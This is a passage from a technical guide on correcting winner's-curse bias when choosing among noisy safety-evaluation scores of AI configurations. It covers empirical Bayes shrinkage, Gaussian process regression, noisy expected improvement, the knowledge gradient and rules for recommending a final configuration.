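The correction depends heavily on the prior, which a developer rarely knows. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores. The average of the scores estimates m. Their variance estimates s² + SE², so subtracting the known noise variance, SE², gives an estimate of s².

The best-known method of this kind is the James–Stein estimator, which calculates the shrinkage factor from the scores. With three or more configurations and independent normal errors of equal variance, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw scores, whatever the true scores are. García Rasines and Young give a formula for how much estimating the factor increases the error. In the running example, with the group mean known, the correct factor would cut the total squared error by 70%, and the estimated factor cuts it by 63%. These reductions are for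 all twenty configurations together, so the winner's corrected score may still be inaccurate.

Twenty scores are too few to estimate the true spread between configurations precisely. In the example, the scores have an average variance of 3.4, of which 2.4 is noise, and the estimate of the remaining 1.0 has a standard error of about 1.1. In 18% of repetitions, this estimate is zero or negative, and the developer would conclude that all twenty configurations are equally safe. In another 10%, the estimated shrinkage factor is above 0.5, and the developer would keep more than half of the winner's lead when only 30% of it is real.

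Pooling results from similar comparisons helps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* estimated the factor during a run from the spread of the candidates' scores and their item-by-item results. With 16 items per test, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too large on average. Shrinking them brought the average within 0.6 points of the result on separate items. The estimate from any single run was much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

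True scores may also not follow a normal distribution. Tweedie's formula, which Robbins reported in 1956, avoids that assumption. Let p(y) be the density of measured scores across the whole group, which is the prior density g(f) blurred by normal noise. Differentiating it under the integral gives

p′(y) = ∫ g(f) × [(f − y)/SE²] × (density of y given f) df = p(y) × (E[f | y] − y)/SE²

and therefore

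E[f | y] = y + SE² × (d/dy) log p(y)

The prior no longer appears in the formula, so a developer needs only the slope of the log density of the scores, which can be estimated from the data. Near the top of the range, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. For a normal prior, this formula reduces to the shrinkage formula above.

Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) uses the posterior mean to correct for selection bias. As García Rasines describes it, the procedure sorts the scores into narrow bins, counts the scores in each bin, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. One of Efron's examples has 5,000 measurements and corrects the top 100. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* covers the method's use in genetics, where researchers score very large numbers of genetic variants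 at once. A developer with twenty configurations has far fewer scores, and the correction for the winner depends on the curve's slope at the top, where there is only one score.

A few very bad configurations inflate the estimated spread, as the disastrous rewrites did in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose a formatting error lowers the score of one of the twenty configurations to 70%, and the other nineteen are unchanged. The variance of the scores rises to about 34, and the estimated shrinkage factor rises to 0.93. The winner's score of 98.4% is then corrected only to 98.1%. A prior with a separate component for broken configurations avoids this, but requires estimating more quantities.

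Empirical Bayes also assumes that the recorded scores represent the whole group. If a team logs only promising configurations, the group mean comes out too high, and so does the winner's corrected score. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in 326,060 results from medical abstracts by modelling which results get reported. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the scores of abandoned configurations.

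### Gaussian process regression

So far the model has assumed that any two configurations are equally similar. In practice, filter thresholds of 0.50 and 0.52 will probably give nearly the same true score, so a developer who finds 98.4% at one and 95% at the other should suspect luck. Gaussian process regression makes this reasoning exact. It is also the model behind most Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration to test.

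A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions. It assigns a joint normal distribution to the true scores of any set of configurations. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the true scores of configurations x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²))

where s is again the spread of true scores and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far apart two configurations must be before their scores become nearly unrelated. For settings such as thresholds and temperatures, the distance |x − x′| is easy to define. For prompts the developer has to choose a measure of similarity, for instance the distance between numerical representations of the texts.

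Let y be the list of measured scores, K the matrix of kernel values between all tested configurations, and k(x) the list of kernel values between configuration x and each tested one. With independent noise of variance SE², the posterior mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + SE² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + SE² I)⁻¹ k(x)

where I is the identity matrix. (Unequal noise changes only this term, replacing SE² I with a list of separate variances along the diagonal.) The formulas also apply to configurations that no one has tested. If no two configurations are related, K is s² I, and the posterior mean at a tested configuration is the shrinkage formula from the start of this section.

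The noise term SE² I lets the fitted curve differ from the measured scores. If a developer sets it to zero, the curve passes exactly through every score, including the lucky one, and the posterior mean no longer corrects any of the winner's curse.

Suppose the winner scores 98.4% at one filter threshold, and the developer has also tested the thresholds just below and above it. Let the true scores at neighbouring thresholds have a correlation of 0.8, with m = 95%, s = 1 point and SE = 1.54 points as before.

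| Scores of the two neighbours | Winner's posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 95% each | 95.7% | 0.72 |
| 97% each | 96.4% | 0.72 |

The developer can learn about the winner without testing it again, because ordinary neighbours lower its estimate and good ones raise it. The effect is modest here because each neighbour's score is as noisy as the winner's own, but it grows as the developer runs more tests on nearby configurations.

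A developer normally estimates m, s, ℓ and the noise variance by choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. This is empirical Bayes again, and it has the same weakness when there are few scores. The estimated length scale ℓ can also be too long, in which case the model smooths over real differences and gives too high an estimate to a bad configuration surrounded by good ones.

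### When the model is wrong

The proof that selection does no harm also covers Gaussian processes, because it uses only the definition of the posterior mean, but it still requires the model to be right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines what happens when the model is wrong. It looks at studies that fit a model to past data, use it to recommend a better policy (such as prices for customers or treatments for patients), and then use the same model to predict how much the policy will gain.

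The first construction has no noise. A decision-maker chooses a setting t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from zero at t = 0 to a maximum of 1 at t₀, just short of t = 1, and then falls steeply back to zero at t = 1. The decision-maker has unlimited data, spread evenly over all settings, and fits a straight line through the origin. The fitted line has slope (1 + t₀)/2, so the model's best setting is t = 1, where it predicts an outcome of (1 + t₀)/2 but the true outcome is zero.

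With t₀ = 0.99, the model explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but at the setting the optimiser picks, it predicts 0.995 and the actual outcome is 0. Its average error is small because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range, which is where that setting lies. Splitting the data does not help, since a second model fitted to fresh data is the same line. A Bayesian who assumed a straight line would do no better, because with unlimited data the posterior mean would settle on this line, with almost no remaining uncertainty.

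A Gaussian process is more flexible than a straight line and would fit the drop after enough tests close to t = 1. But a search with twenty or fifty tests may have none there, and a Gaussian process with a long length scale would then predict good scores past the edge.

Choosing a more flexible model does not fully solve the problem either. In the second construction, a person's outcome depends only on one personal characteristic x, with strength b, and not on whether the person goes to location A or B. Because nearly everyone in the past data went to B, an effect of x at both locations fits the data about as well as an effect only at B. Ridge regression, a method that keeps coefficients small, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. The resulting policy sends people with negative x to A, with a predicted gain of about 0.2b. The real gain is zero, even though the model family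 includes the true model and the predictions are accurate, stable and made from separate data.

This is compatible with the proof, even though a ridge estimate is itself a posterior mean under a normal prior on the coefficients, because the two results average over different things. The proof averages over all the truths that the prior allows, including those where x matters only at B and the policy does better than estimated. Bastani and colleagues fix one truth and examine what happens there. A developer who releases a single system faces only one truth, so being unbiased on average over imagined alternatives gives limited reassurance unless the prior describes those alternatives well.

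To see how large the effect could be in practice, they simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations to raise employment. They modelled it on a published American study but generated the outcomes so that no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based methods trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still gave estimated gains of around 60%, compared with the 22 to 75% in published studies of the real problem. The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation would have produced large estimated gains even if there were none, but it does not show that the published gains were false.

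The practice is widespread in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for 2015 to 2024 and found 875 results, from which the language model GPT-5.2 picked 111 possible cases based on titles and abstracts. The researchers read those in full and kept 55 papers that learned a policy from data and reported its improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy. Authors most often defended the result by citing the model's accuracy (25 papers) or stability (19). Nine papers gave a confidence interval, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

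In safety evaluation, a developer can run the chosen configuration, whereas Bastani and colleagues study decisions whose outcomes no one observed, such as what would have happened to a refugee sent elsewhere. They also accept that the usual corrections work when someone compares a limited number of options and measures each one directly, as in the example of twenty configurations. Their models were regressions and collections of decision trees, not Gaussian processes, so the size of the error in a typical configuration search is unknown. It is probably largest when the winner's posterior mean depends mainly on its neighbours because the developer tested the winner only very briefly or not at all.

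## Choosing what to test next with noisy expected improvement

The developer in the running example tests a fixed set of twenty configurations and then corrects the scores. Often the set is not fixed, because a system with even six adjustable settings has far too many combinations to test them all. The developer instead uses the scores so far to decide what to test next, and Bayesian optimisation automates that decision. With noisy evaluations, a lucky score can then misdirect later tests as well as inflate the final report.

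The procedure is a loop:

1. The developer tests a first batch of configurations spread evenly over the possible settings.
2. A Gaussian process fitted to the scores gives a posterior mean and standard deviation for every configuration, tested or not.
3. A numerical search finds the configuration with the highest value of the acquisition function, the formula that rates how useful a test would be.
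4. The developer tests that configuration, adds its score to the data and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

### Expected improvement with exact scores

Expected improvement (EI) is one of the most widely used acquisition functions. Močkus proposed it in the 1970s, and Jones, Schonlau and Welch popularized it in 1998 for computer simulations that return the same answer every time. With exact scores, the incumbent is the tested configuration with the highest score, f*. If the developer tests configuration x, the gain is max(0, f(x) − f*), because the developer can keep the incumbent if x is worse.

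Before the test, the model describes f(x) as normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write f(x) = μ + σt, where t is a standard normal draw, and let z = (μ − f*)/σ. The gain is positive when t exceeds −z, so its average is

EI(x) = ∫ (μ − f* + σt) φ(t) dt, taken from −z to infinity

= (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

The last step holds because the integral of tφ(t) from −z to infinity is φ(z). EI rises by Φ(z) for each point of predicted score and by φ(z) for each point of uncertainty. The ratio of these two slopes sets the balance between exploitation (testing what already looks good) and exploration (testing what is poorly known).

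### How a lucky incumbent misleads the search

With noisy scores, the developer no longer knows f*. The highest measured score is a poor substitute because selection biases it upward. In the running example with a true spread of 1 point, the winner measures 98.4% on average, while its posterior mean is 96.0%. A new kind of configuration with a posterior mean of 95.5% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points has an EI of 0.27 points if f* is set to 96.0%. If f* is set to 98.4%, the EI falls to 0.003 points, about 87 times less.

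The search only looks for the candidate with the highest EI, so a drop in EI matters only if it differs between candidates. It differs a great deal, as two more candidates show.

| Candidate's posterior mean and standard deviation | EI against 98.4% (points) | EI against 96.0% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5%, 0.8 points | 0.0023 | 0.63 |
| 95.5%, 1.2 points | 0.0031 | 0.27 |
| 94.5%, 1.8 points | 0.0097 | 0.20 |

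Comparing candidates with the incumbent's lucky reading of 98.4% instead of its corrected score reverses their order. The developer would next test the candidate with the worst prediction rather than the best, because only a very uncertain configuration has much chance of scoring that high. If the developer stops searching once no candidate has an EI above 0.05 points, the lucky reading also ends the search here, leaving a good candidate untested.

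More testing does not fix this, because the highest reading so far can only go up. A lucky reading stays in the formula until a higher one replaces it. In *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when a reading exceeds the best true score available. As tests accumulate, the model's uncertainty shrinks but the gap between its predictions and the highest reading does not close, so z falls without limit. The ratio Φ(z)/φ(z) then goes to zero, so predicted scores have almost no effect on the search, which tests wherever uncertainty is greatest. They suggest that this explains why others had found the method brittle, and they conjecture but do not prove that it keeps the search from settling on good configurations.

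### Earlier repairs

The simplest repair, which Gramacy and Lee proposed in 2011, replaces f* with the highest posterior mean. This "plug-in" formula gives the right-hand column of the table. It removes most of the error caused by a lucky reading, but it treats the posterior mean as an exact score. In the example, it ignores the standard deviation of 0.84 points in the winner's true score. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) report in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* that the plug-in often proposed clusters of similar configurations and explored too little. They also cite a 2008 study by Vazquez and colleagues in which the plug-in was slow to reach the optimum.

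Augmented EI, from Huang and colleagues in 2006, deals with both the incumbent and the exploration. It picks the incumbent by a cautious criterion, the posterior mean minus one standard deviation, so that a configuration with a high but doubtful estimate does not qualify. It then measures EI against that configuration's posterior mean and multiplies the result by

1 − SE/√(σ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of one test. The factor is small where the model is already fairly sure, because another noisy test there would teach little. With SE = 1.54 points, it is 0.21 for the new candidate (σ = 1.2) and 0.12 for a configuration that the developer has already tested once (σ = 0.84). The factor works in practice, but Letham and colleagues object that it does not follow from any statement of what the developer is trying to achieve.

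Quantile EI, from Picheny and colleagues, scores both the current winner and the new candidate by a pessimistic quantile, such as the posterior mean minus one standard deviation. It then calculates how much the next test is expected to raise the best such quantile. In the example, the winner's quantile is about 95.2%. After one test of 200 items, the new candidate's standard deviation would be 0.95 points, so its posterior mean would have to reach 96.1% to take the lead. The method's weak point is the choice of quantile. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* that the user has to set the quantile level, the number of repeats to add at a time and the rule for when to stop adding them. When Letham and colleagues wrote, nobody had adapted augmented EI or quantile EI to handle constraints.

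### Noisy expected improvement

Letham and colleagues, then at Facebook, went back to the definition of the gain. If the developer knew the true scores of all n tested configurations, ordinary EI would be correct. The developer does not know them, but the Gaussian process gives a probability for every possible list of true scores f = (f₁, …, fₙ). Noisy expected improvement (NEI) is ordinary EI averaged over these lists:

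NEI(x) = ∫ EI(x | f) p(f | D) df

Here D is the data, p(f | D) is the posterior density of the list f, and EI(x | f) is the EI that the developer would calculate if the scores in f were exact measurements. The developer needs no substitute for f*, because every list has its own highest entry.

The integral has one dimension per tested configuration and no closed form, so Letham and colleagues approximate it by sampling:

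1. Estimate the kernel's parameters from the data, and compute the posterior mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of the tested configurations' true scores.
2. Find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ.
3. Take N points t₁, …, t_N in the n-dimensional unit cube and turn each into a plausible list of true scores, f_k = μ + A Φ⁻¹(t_k), applying Φ⁻¹ to every coordinate.
4. For each list, build a Gaussian process that treats the scores in it as exact, with the same kernel parameters.
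5. For a candidate x, compute ordinary EI in each of the N models, with the highest score in that model's list as f*, and average the results.

Only the last step involves the candidate. The software therefore builds the N models once and reuses them for every candidate it considers.

In the running example, the highest of the twenty plausible true scores averages 96.9%, well above the winner's posterior mean of 96.0%, because one of the twenty is probably better than that, though the developer cannot tell which. If the new candidate's true score is unrelated to the other twenty, its NEI averages 0.10 points. That is about thirty times the EI against the lucky reading, but little more than a third of the plug-in figure. The plug-in figure is too high because it compares the candidate with only one tested configuration and ignores the chance that another is better.

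NEI also accounts for correlations between configurations' scores. Suppose two candidates have the same posterior mean and standard deviation, but one is nearly a copy of the incumbent. If the near-copy scores high, the incumbent probably has a high true score too, so the gain is small. The plug-in formula gives both candidates the same value, but NEI gives the near-copy a lower one because its predicted score follows the incumbent's sampled score in every sampled model.

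The points in step 3 can be random, as in ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, but random points clump, and a second list of scores nearly identical to the first adds little information. Letham and colleagues instead use a Sobol sequence, a fixed pattern of points designed to fill the cube evenly, which makes the method quasi-Monte Carlo. With random points, the error shrinks like 1/√N. With quasi-random points, the theoretical rate is (log N)ᵈ/N in d dimensions, which gives no useful guarantee when d is 20 and N is 16. The method works better than that formula implies, probably because EI depends mainly on the scores of nearby configurations and of the few that might be best.

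A check of this used five tested configurations and five with results still pending. On one test problem, quasi-random points reached the same accuracy as ordinary ones with half as many samples. For the main goal of finding the configuration with the highest NEI, 16 quasi-random samples did as well as 50 ordinary ones.

NEI can also account for tests that are still running. A developer who runs five tests at once chooses one configuration, adds its unknown true score to the sampled lists, and then chooses the next. A near-duplicate of a pending configuration has a low NEI, so the batch is more varied.

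### Noisy constraints

A filter that blocks every request has a perfect safety score, so a developer searching for safe configurations also needs a constraint, such as refusing at most 5% of harmless requests. When measurements are exact, the standard method (Schonlau and colleagues, 1998) uses the best tested configuration that meets the constraint as the incumbent, and multiplies a candidate's EI by the probability that the candidate meets the constraint.

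Noise again makes the incumbent uncertain, because a configuration that appears to meet a constraint may not. If a configuration wrongly refuses 8 of 200 harmless requests, its measured rate is 4% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Without other information, the chance that its true rate is below 5% is only about three in four. In 2014, Gelbart and colleagues proposed accepting a configuration as the incumbent only if the model gives it at least a 95% probability of meeting each constraint. Letham and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, the search keeps returning to the neighbourhood of a promising configuration until its probability passes the threshold.

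NEI handles constraints by sampling them as well. Each sample contains a plausible true refusal rate for every tested configuration next to its plausible safety score. Within one sample there is no doubt about which configurations meet the constraint, so the best of those is the incumbent. If none does, the formula uses a fallback score L, set below any plausible score, and the value of a candidate becomes (μ − L) times its probability of meeting the constraints. Averaging over the constraint values c as well as the scores gives

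NEI(x) = ∫∫ EI(x | f, c) p(f | D) p(c | D) dc df

This formula assumes that the safety score and the constraint are independent given the data. That is doubtful for refusals, because a prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. Letham and colleagues found a strong trade-off of this kind in one of their tests and left correlated outcomes as an open problem.

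### Experiments

Letham and colleagues compared NEI with three alternatives on four synthetic problems, which had two or six adjustable settings and one or two constraints. "EI with heuristics" used the same Gaussian process and software as NEI but used the plug-in incumbent. The other two, both from the Spearmint software package, were predictive entropy search, which chooses the tests that should most reduce uncertainty about where the optimum lies, and EI with a stricter rule for constraints. Every run began with five evenly spread configurations and continued with nine batches of five, for 50 evaluations in all. The researchers repeated each run 100 times with fresh noise.

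NEI found the best configurations on three problems and tied with predictive entropy search on the fourth. The comparison with EI plus heuristics is the most informative because the two methods are identical when there is no noise, so NEI's advantage must come from how it treats the noise. The Spearmint version of EI did worse than the plug-in version, largely because it accepted an incumbent only if each constraint held with 99% probability. Often no tested configuration qualified, and the search then ignored the objective and looked only for configurations that would meet the constraints.

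In the first of two tests on Facebook's own systems, the researchers tuned six settings of a system that collects and ranks content. The measurement errors were about as large as the effects they were looking for. They tested 31 evenly spread configurations and then three that NEI proposed. One of the three met the constraint and was better than the existing setup and all 31 earlier configurations.

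The other test tuned seven settings of the compiler that runs Facebook's web code, to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. The first 30 configurations were evenly spread, and NEI chose the next 70. Nearly all of those 70 used less processor time than the existing settings, and the median probability of meeting the memory limit rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The best configuration was the 83rd, and the new settings went into the public version of the compiler.

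The two field tests show that the method is practical, but without comparison groups they can't show that NEI did better than the plug-in would have. The reported gains are also the model's estimates for configurations picked as the best. Shrinkage in the Gaussian process should remove much of the luck from these estimates, but Letham and colleagues do not report a fresh test of the winners.

A limitation that matters more for safety evaluation is that the researchers gave every method the true noise variance in the simulations. They justify this choice by the large randomised experiments they had in mind, which give a reliable standard error with each result. A developer who scores a pass rate has only the usual formula, which understates the noise. If the developer in the example enters a standard error half its true size, the winner's posterior mean is 97.1% instead of 96.0%. The sampled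 scores then stay close to the measured ones, and NEI behaves more like EI with a lucky incumbent.

### Repeating a test and the knowledge gradient

NEI is always zero for a configuration the developer has already tested. That configuration's own score is in every sampled list, so it can't exceed the highest score in the list. A developer who follows NEI will therefore never repeat a test, however uncertain the first result was.

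With continuous settings this does little harm. A developer who is unsure about a filter threshold of 0.50 can test 0.49 and 0.51, and the Gaussian process uses those results to improve its estimate at 0.50. Letham and colleagues observed NEI testing neighbouring points like this near the optimum. But two prompts may have no useful neighbours between them. If a developer has tested each of twenty prompts once, NEI is zero for all of them and gives no guidance, although the developer is far from knowing which is best. Letham and colleagues say that this rules NEI out for discrete problems.

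The knowledge gradient avoids the problem by valuing a test differently. It assumes that the developer will deploy the configuration with the highest posterior mean, and it measures how much one more test should raise that highest mean:

KG(x) = E[highest posterior mean after testing x] − highest posterior mean now

A repeat can be valuable on this measure, because a bad second result for the winner would lead the developer to switch to the runner-up. For configurations whose true scores are unrelated, the formula is short. A test with standard error SE moves the posterior mean of x by a random amount with standard deviation

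σ̃ = σ²/√(σ² + SE²)

and if g is the gap between the posterior mean of x and the best of the others,

KG(x) = σ̃ φ(g/σ̃) − g Φ(−g/σ̃)

The table shows both measures for the running example, with 200 fresh items for the next test. The runner-up's posterior mean is 0.25 points below the winner's, the average gap. The NEI figures are averages over the possible results of the first twenty tests.

| Next test | Posterior mean and standard deviation | NEI (points) | Knowledge gradient (points) |
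|---|---|---|---|
| The winner again | 96.0%, 0.84 points | 0 | 0.065 |
| The runner-up again | 95.75%, 0.84 points | 0 | 0.065 |
| A 21st configuration like the others | 95.0%, 1.0 point | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| The new kind of configuration | 95.5%, 1.2 points | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Both measures rank the new kind of configuration first. If it is not available, NEI is highest for testing a 21st ordinary configuration, but the knowledge gradient is about nine times as high for retesting either of the top two as for testing the 21st. The 21st configuration has some chance of being the best, but a single noisy test would rarely provide strong enough evidence of this to change the developer's choice.

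The knowledge gradient can also mislead because it measures the value of only the next test. If the developer retests the winner on ten items instead of 200, the knowledge gradient drops to about 0.0002 points, since ten items almost never change the decision. But twenty such tests together are worth 0.065 points. Developers who use the knowledge gradient should therefore calculate it for tests of a realistic size.

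Picheny and colleagues benchmarked methods for noisy problems in 2013, before NEI was introduced, and augmented EI and the knowledge gradient generally did best. Letham and colleagues still built on EI because constraints are hard to add to the knowledge gradient. The highest posterior mean would have to account for uncertainty about which configurations are acceptable, and the calculation would then lose its convenient form. The knowledge gradient is the better fit for choosing among a few dozen prompts with one safety score, while NEI suits searches over continuous settings with several constraints.

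The best number of runs per configuration also depends on the total budget. Wang, Xia and colleagues study searches in which each run gives one noisy result and the user divides a fixed number of runs between trying more configurations and repeating each one. For a safety evaluation, a run would be one response to one item. They derive an upper limit on the regret of the final choice, which is lowest when the number of runs per configuration grows like the logarithm of the total. Fewer runs per configuration make the estimates of the noise too unreliable, while more leave too few configurations covered. The result gives only the rate of growth, so a developer with 4,000 responses can't use it to decide between 50 and 200 for each configuration.

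### Later versions

Zhou, Ma and Blaschko (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, looked for a formula that accounts for an uncertain incumbent without any sampling. They take the tested configuration with the highest posterior mean, x⁺, and treat its true score as unknown. The difference f(x) − f(x⁺) is then normal, with variance

σ²(x) + σ²(x⁺) − 2 cov(x, x⁺)

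and the usual EI formula applies with the square root of this variance in place of σ. For the new candidate in the example, the result is 0.37 points if its true score is unrelated to the winner's and 0.11 if the two have a posterior correlation of 0.8. The plug-in value is 0.27 in both cases. The correction thus captures the effect of near-duplicates at almost no cost. It still compares the candidate with only one tested configuration, which is why 0.37 is so far above the NEI of 0.10.

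Zhou and colleagues argued that their formula should replace the classic one in software and textbooks, but current practice has stayed with sampling. BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, offers NEI in several forms and strongly recommends the versions that compute its logarithm, for numerical reasons. Suppose a candidate has a posterior mean of 84% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the incumbent is at 96%. The candidate's EI is below 10⁻³⁵⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Over a whole region of such candidates, the computed function is flat, so a search that follows the slope upwards cannot make progress. The logarithm is a manageable negative number with a usable slope. Taking it helps the software find the candidate with the highest NEI more reliably, without changing which candidate that is.

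According to the library's documentation, the version of NEI closest to Letham and colleagues' algorithm works only if the user supplies the noise variance. A second version jointly samples the true scores of the candidate and the tested configurations, and its documentation states no such requirement. It also applies constraints sample by sample, so it can use a model in which safety and refusals are correlated. The library also offers plain EI, with an incumbent that the documentation describes as "assumed noiseless", but the example code for one version sets the incumbent to the highest measured score. Copying that line for a noisy evaluation brings back the problem of an incumbent inflated by luck.

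### Convergence results since 2025

For decades there was little theory about EI with noisy measurements. Wang, Wang and colleagues proved the first upper bounds on the cumulative regret of unmodified noisy EI. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all tests, of the gap between the best true score and the true score of the configuration tested. If the incumbent is the highest posterior mean, the average regret per test goes to zero, whether the maximum is taken over all configurations or only over those already tested. For a very smooth objective, the bound on the average shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4) after T tests, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many tests. They could not prove the same when the incumbent is the highest measured score. They recommend using the highest posterior mean over tested configurations, which takes much less computation than searching all configurations and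 has only a slightly weaker guarantee.

A companion paper by an overlapping group has a more encouraging title than content for a safety evaluator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of Noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, prove how fast the search error shrinks when the highest measured score is the incumbent. But they define the error as the gap between the best *measured* value and the best true one. A lucky reading closes this gap just as well as a good configuration does. In the original example of twenty equal configurations, the error would usually be gone after two or three tests. (*Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret*, from 2026, covers only exact measurements.)

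In their analysis, Wang, Xia and colleagues find that the best incumbent is an optimistic one, which is the highest value, over all configurations, of the posterior mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Like an incumbent set by a lucky reading, it starts higher than any realistic score and pushes the search toward uncertain configurations. This finding is still compatible with the case against lucky incumbents, because the optimistic incumbent comes down as tests reduce the uncertainty and a lucky reading never does.

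They tested the resulting method on six problems against augmented EI, quantile EI and a third older method. With about 5,000 to 22,000 runs, it had the lowest average regret on all six, but with smaller budgets the ranking varied by problem. The twenty configurations in the running example use 4,000 responses, just below that range. The running example is also noisier. A single pass-or-fail response at 95% has a standard deviation of 22 points, nearly six times the typical range of the twenty true scores, whereas the noise in these experiments was at most three times the range. The comparison did not include NEI, and none of the theoretical limits applies to it, so the case for NEI rests on its derivation and on the simulations by Letham and colleagues.

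### NEI does not certify the winner's score

NEI helps a developer decide which configuration to test next, but it does not estimate how safe the chosen configuration is or correct its measured score for luck. Letham and colleagues judged their method by the quality of the configurations it found, and did not measure how far the winners' scores overstated their true values.

Even a successful search can leave a large selection bias. Near the optimum, NEI selects many similar configurations, which makes up for the lack of repeated tests. Suppose thirty of these configurations each have a true score of 96.5%, and each is tested on its own 200 items. The search has done well, since a typical configuration scores 95%. But the configuration with the best measured score fails only 2.3 items on average, so its measured failure rate is about 1.2%, while its true rate is 3.5%.

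## Which configuration to recommend at the end

When the testing budget runs out, the developer has to pick one configuration to release. This would be trivial if the scores were exact, but with noisy scores the developer needs a separate rule for choosing. The acquisition function can't serve as that rule. NEI, for example, is zero for every configuration the developer has tested, so it can't rank them.

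*A Tutorial on Kriging-Based Stochastic Simulation Optimization* (Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2025) treats the final choice of configuration, or "identification", as a separate stage. Kriging is an older name for Gaussian process regression. Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse report that people still commonly choose the configuration with the best sample mean, which in a safety evaluation is the highest measured score.

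Other rules use the model as well. A developer can pick the highest posterior mean among the tested configurations, or the highest posterior mean anywhere in the search space, including configurations that no one has run. A more cautious developer can pick the best pessimistic quantile, which is the highest value of

posterior mean − c × posterior standard deviation

for some positive c. With c = 1, the true score has a 16% chance of lying below this value, and with c = 1.64 a 5% chance.

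### Equal noise and unrelated configurations

In the running example, with a true spread of 1 point and 200 items per configuration, all four rules normally pick the same configuration. The posterior mean is m + B(y − m), where m and B are the same for all twenty configurations and B is positive, so a higher score means a higher posterior mean. The posterior standard deviation is also the same for all twenty, so subtracting a multiple of it doesn't change the order. An untested configuration unrelated to the others has a posterior mean of 95%, and the winner's posterior mean is nearly always higher.

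Shrinkage therefore lowers the estimate here from 98.4% to 96.0% on average, but it doesn't change which prompt is selected. A developer who only needs to choose which of twenty equally tested, unrelated prompts to release gains nothing from the shrinkage model.

### Tests of different lengths

Developers often screen many configurations briefly and test the promising ones for longer. Suppose one configuration passes all 50 items of a quick screening and another passes 980 of 1,000 items in a longer test. In the table, the group mean is still 95% and the spread is still 1 point, and both noise variances are calculated from that 95% pass rate.

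| | 50 of 50 | 980 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 100% | 98% |
| Standard error (points) | 3.08 | 0.69 |
| Shrinkage factor B | 0.095 | 0.68 |
| Posterior mean | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Posterior standard deviation (points) | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Pessimistic quantile, c = 1 | 94.5% | 96.5% |

The first configuration has the higher measured score, with a perfect result on 50 items against 98% on 1,000 for the second, but the second has the higher posterior mean and pessimistic quantile. A perfect score on 50 items is weak evidence because a configuration with a true score of 95% achieves one 7.7% of the time. If the developer screens twenty such configurations independently, at least one gets a perfect score 80% of the time, and a developer who selects by highest score would then choose it over the configuration with 98% on 1,000 items.

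The mistake makes the recommended configuration less safe on average, as well as making the report less accurate. If ten of the twenty configurations in the running example had 50-item tests and the other ten had 1,000-item tests, choosing the highest measured score would give an average true score of roughly 95.5%, not much better than choosing at random. Choosing the highest posterior mean would give a little over 96%.

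The noise variance should not be calculated from each configuration's own measured rate. For 50 passes out of 50, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and the model would treat 100% as exact. This mistake is easy to make in Ax, Meta's open-source platform for Bayesian optimisation, where a standard error of zero marks a score as noiseless. If the developer leaves the standard error out, Ax estimates a noise level from the data, but without accounting for one test being twenty times as long as the other.

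### Neighbours and untested configurations

The scores of related configurations can change which one to choose, even when all tests are equally long. Suppose a developer tests two filter thresholds from separate parts of the search space, along with the two neighbours of each, using 200 items per threshold. As before, neighbouring thresholds have a correlation of 0.8. The first threshold scores 98.5%, but both its neighbours score 95%. The second scores 97.5%, and both its neighbours score 97%. The posterior mean is 95.8% for the first and 96.2% for the second, so the developer should choose the second despite its lower score.

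The same reasoning can lead a developer to recommend a configuration that no one has tested. Suppose two thresholds both score 98% on 200 items, and an untested one midway between them has a correlation of 0.8 with each. The posterior mean is 96.3% for the untested threshold and 96.1% for the two tested ones. The untested threshold has the higher mean because it is strongly correlated with both tested ones, which are only weakly correlated with each other. Its posterior standard deviation is also slightly smaller (0.81 points against 0.82), so choosing by a pessimistic quantile would give the same recommendation.

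*Practical Batch Bayesian Optimization for Less Expensive Functions* (2018) recommends the configuration with the highest posterior mean anywhere in the space, because its search spreads some tests out to explore and may never test the configuration the model predicts is best. Researchers also often use this rule to compare search methods that choose tests for their information value, where a wrong recommendation only lowers a method's score.

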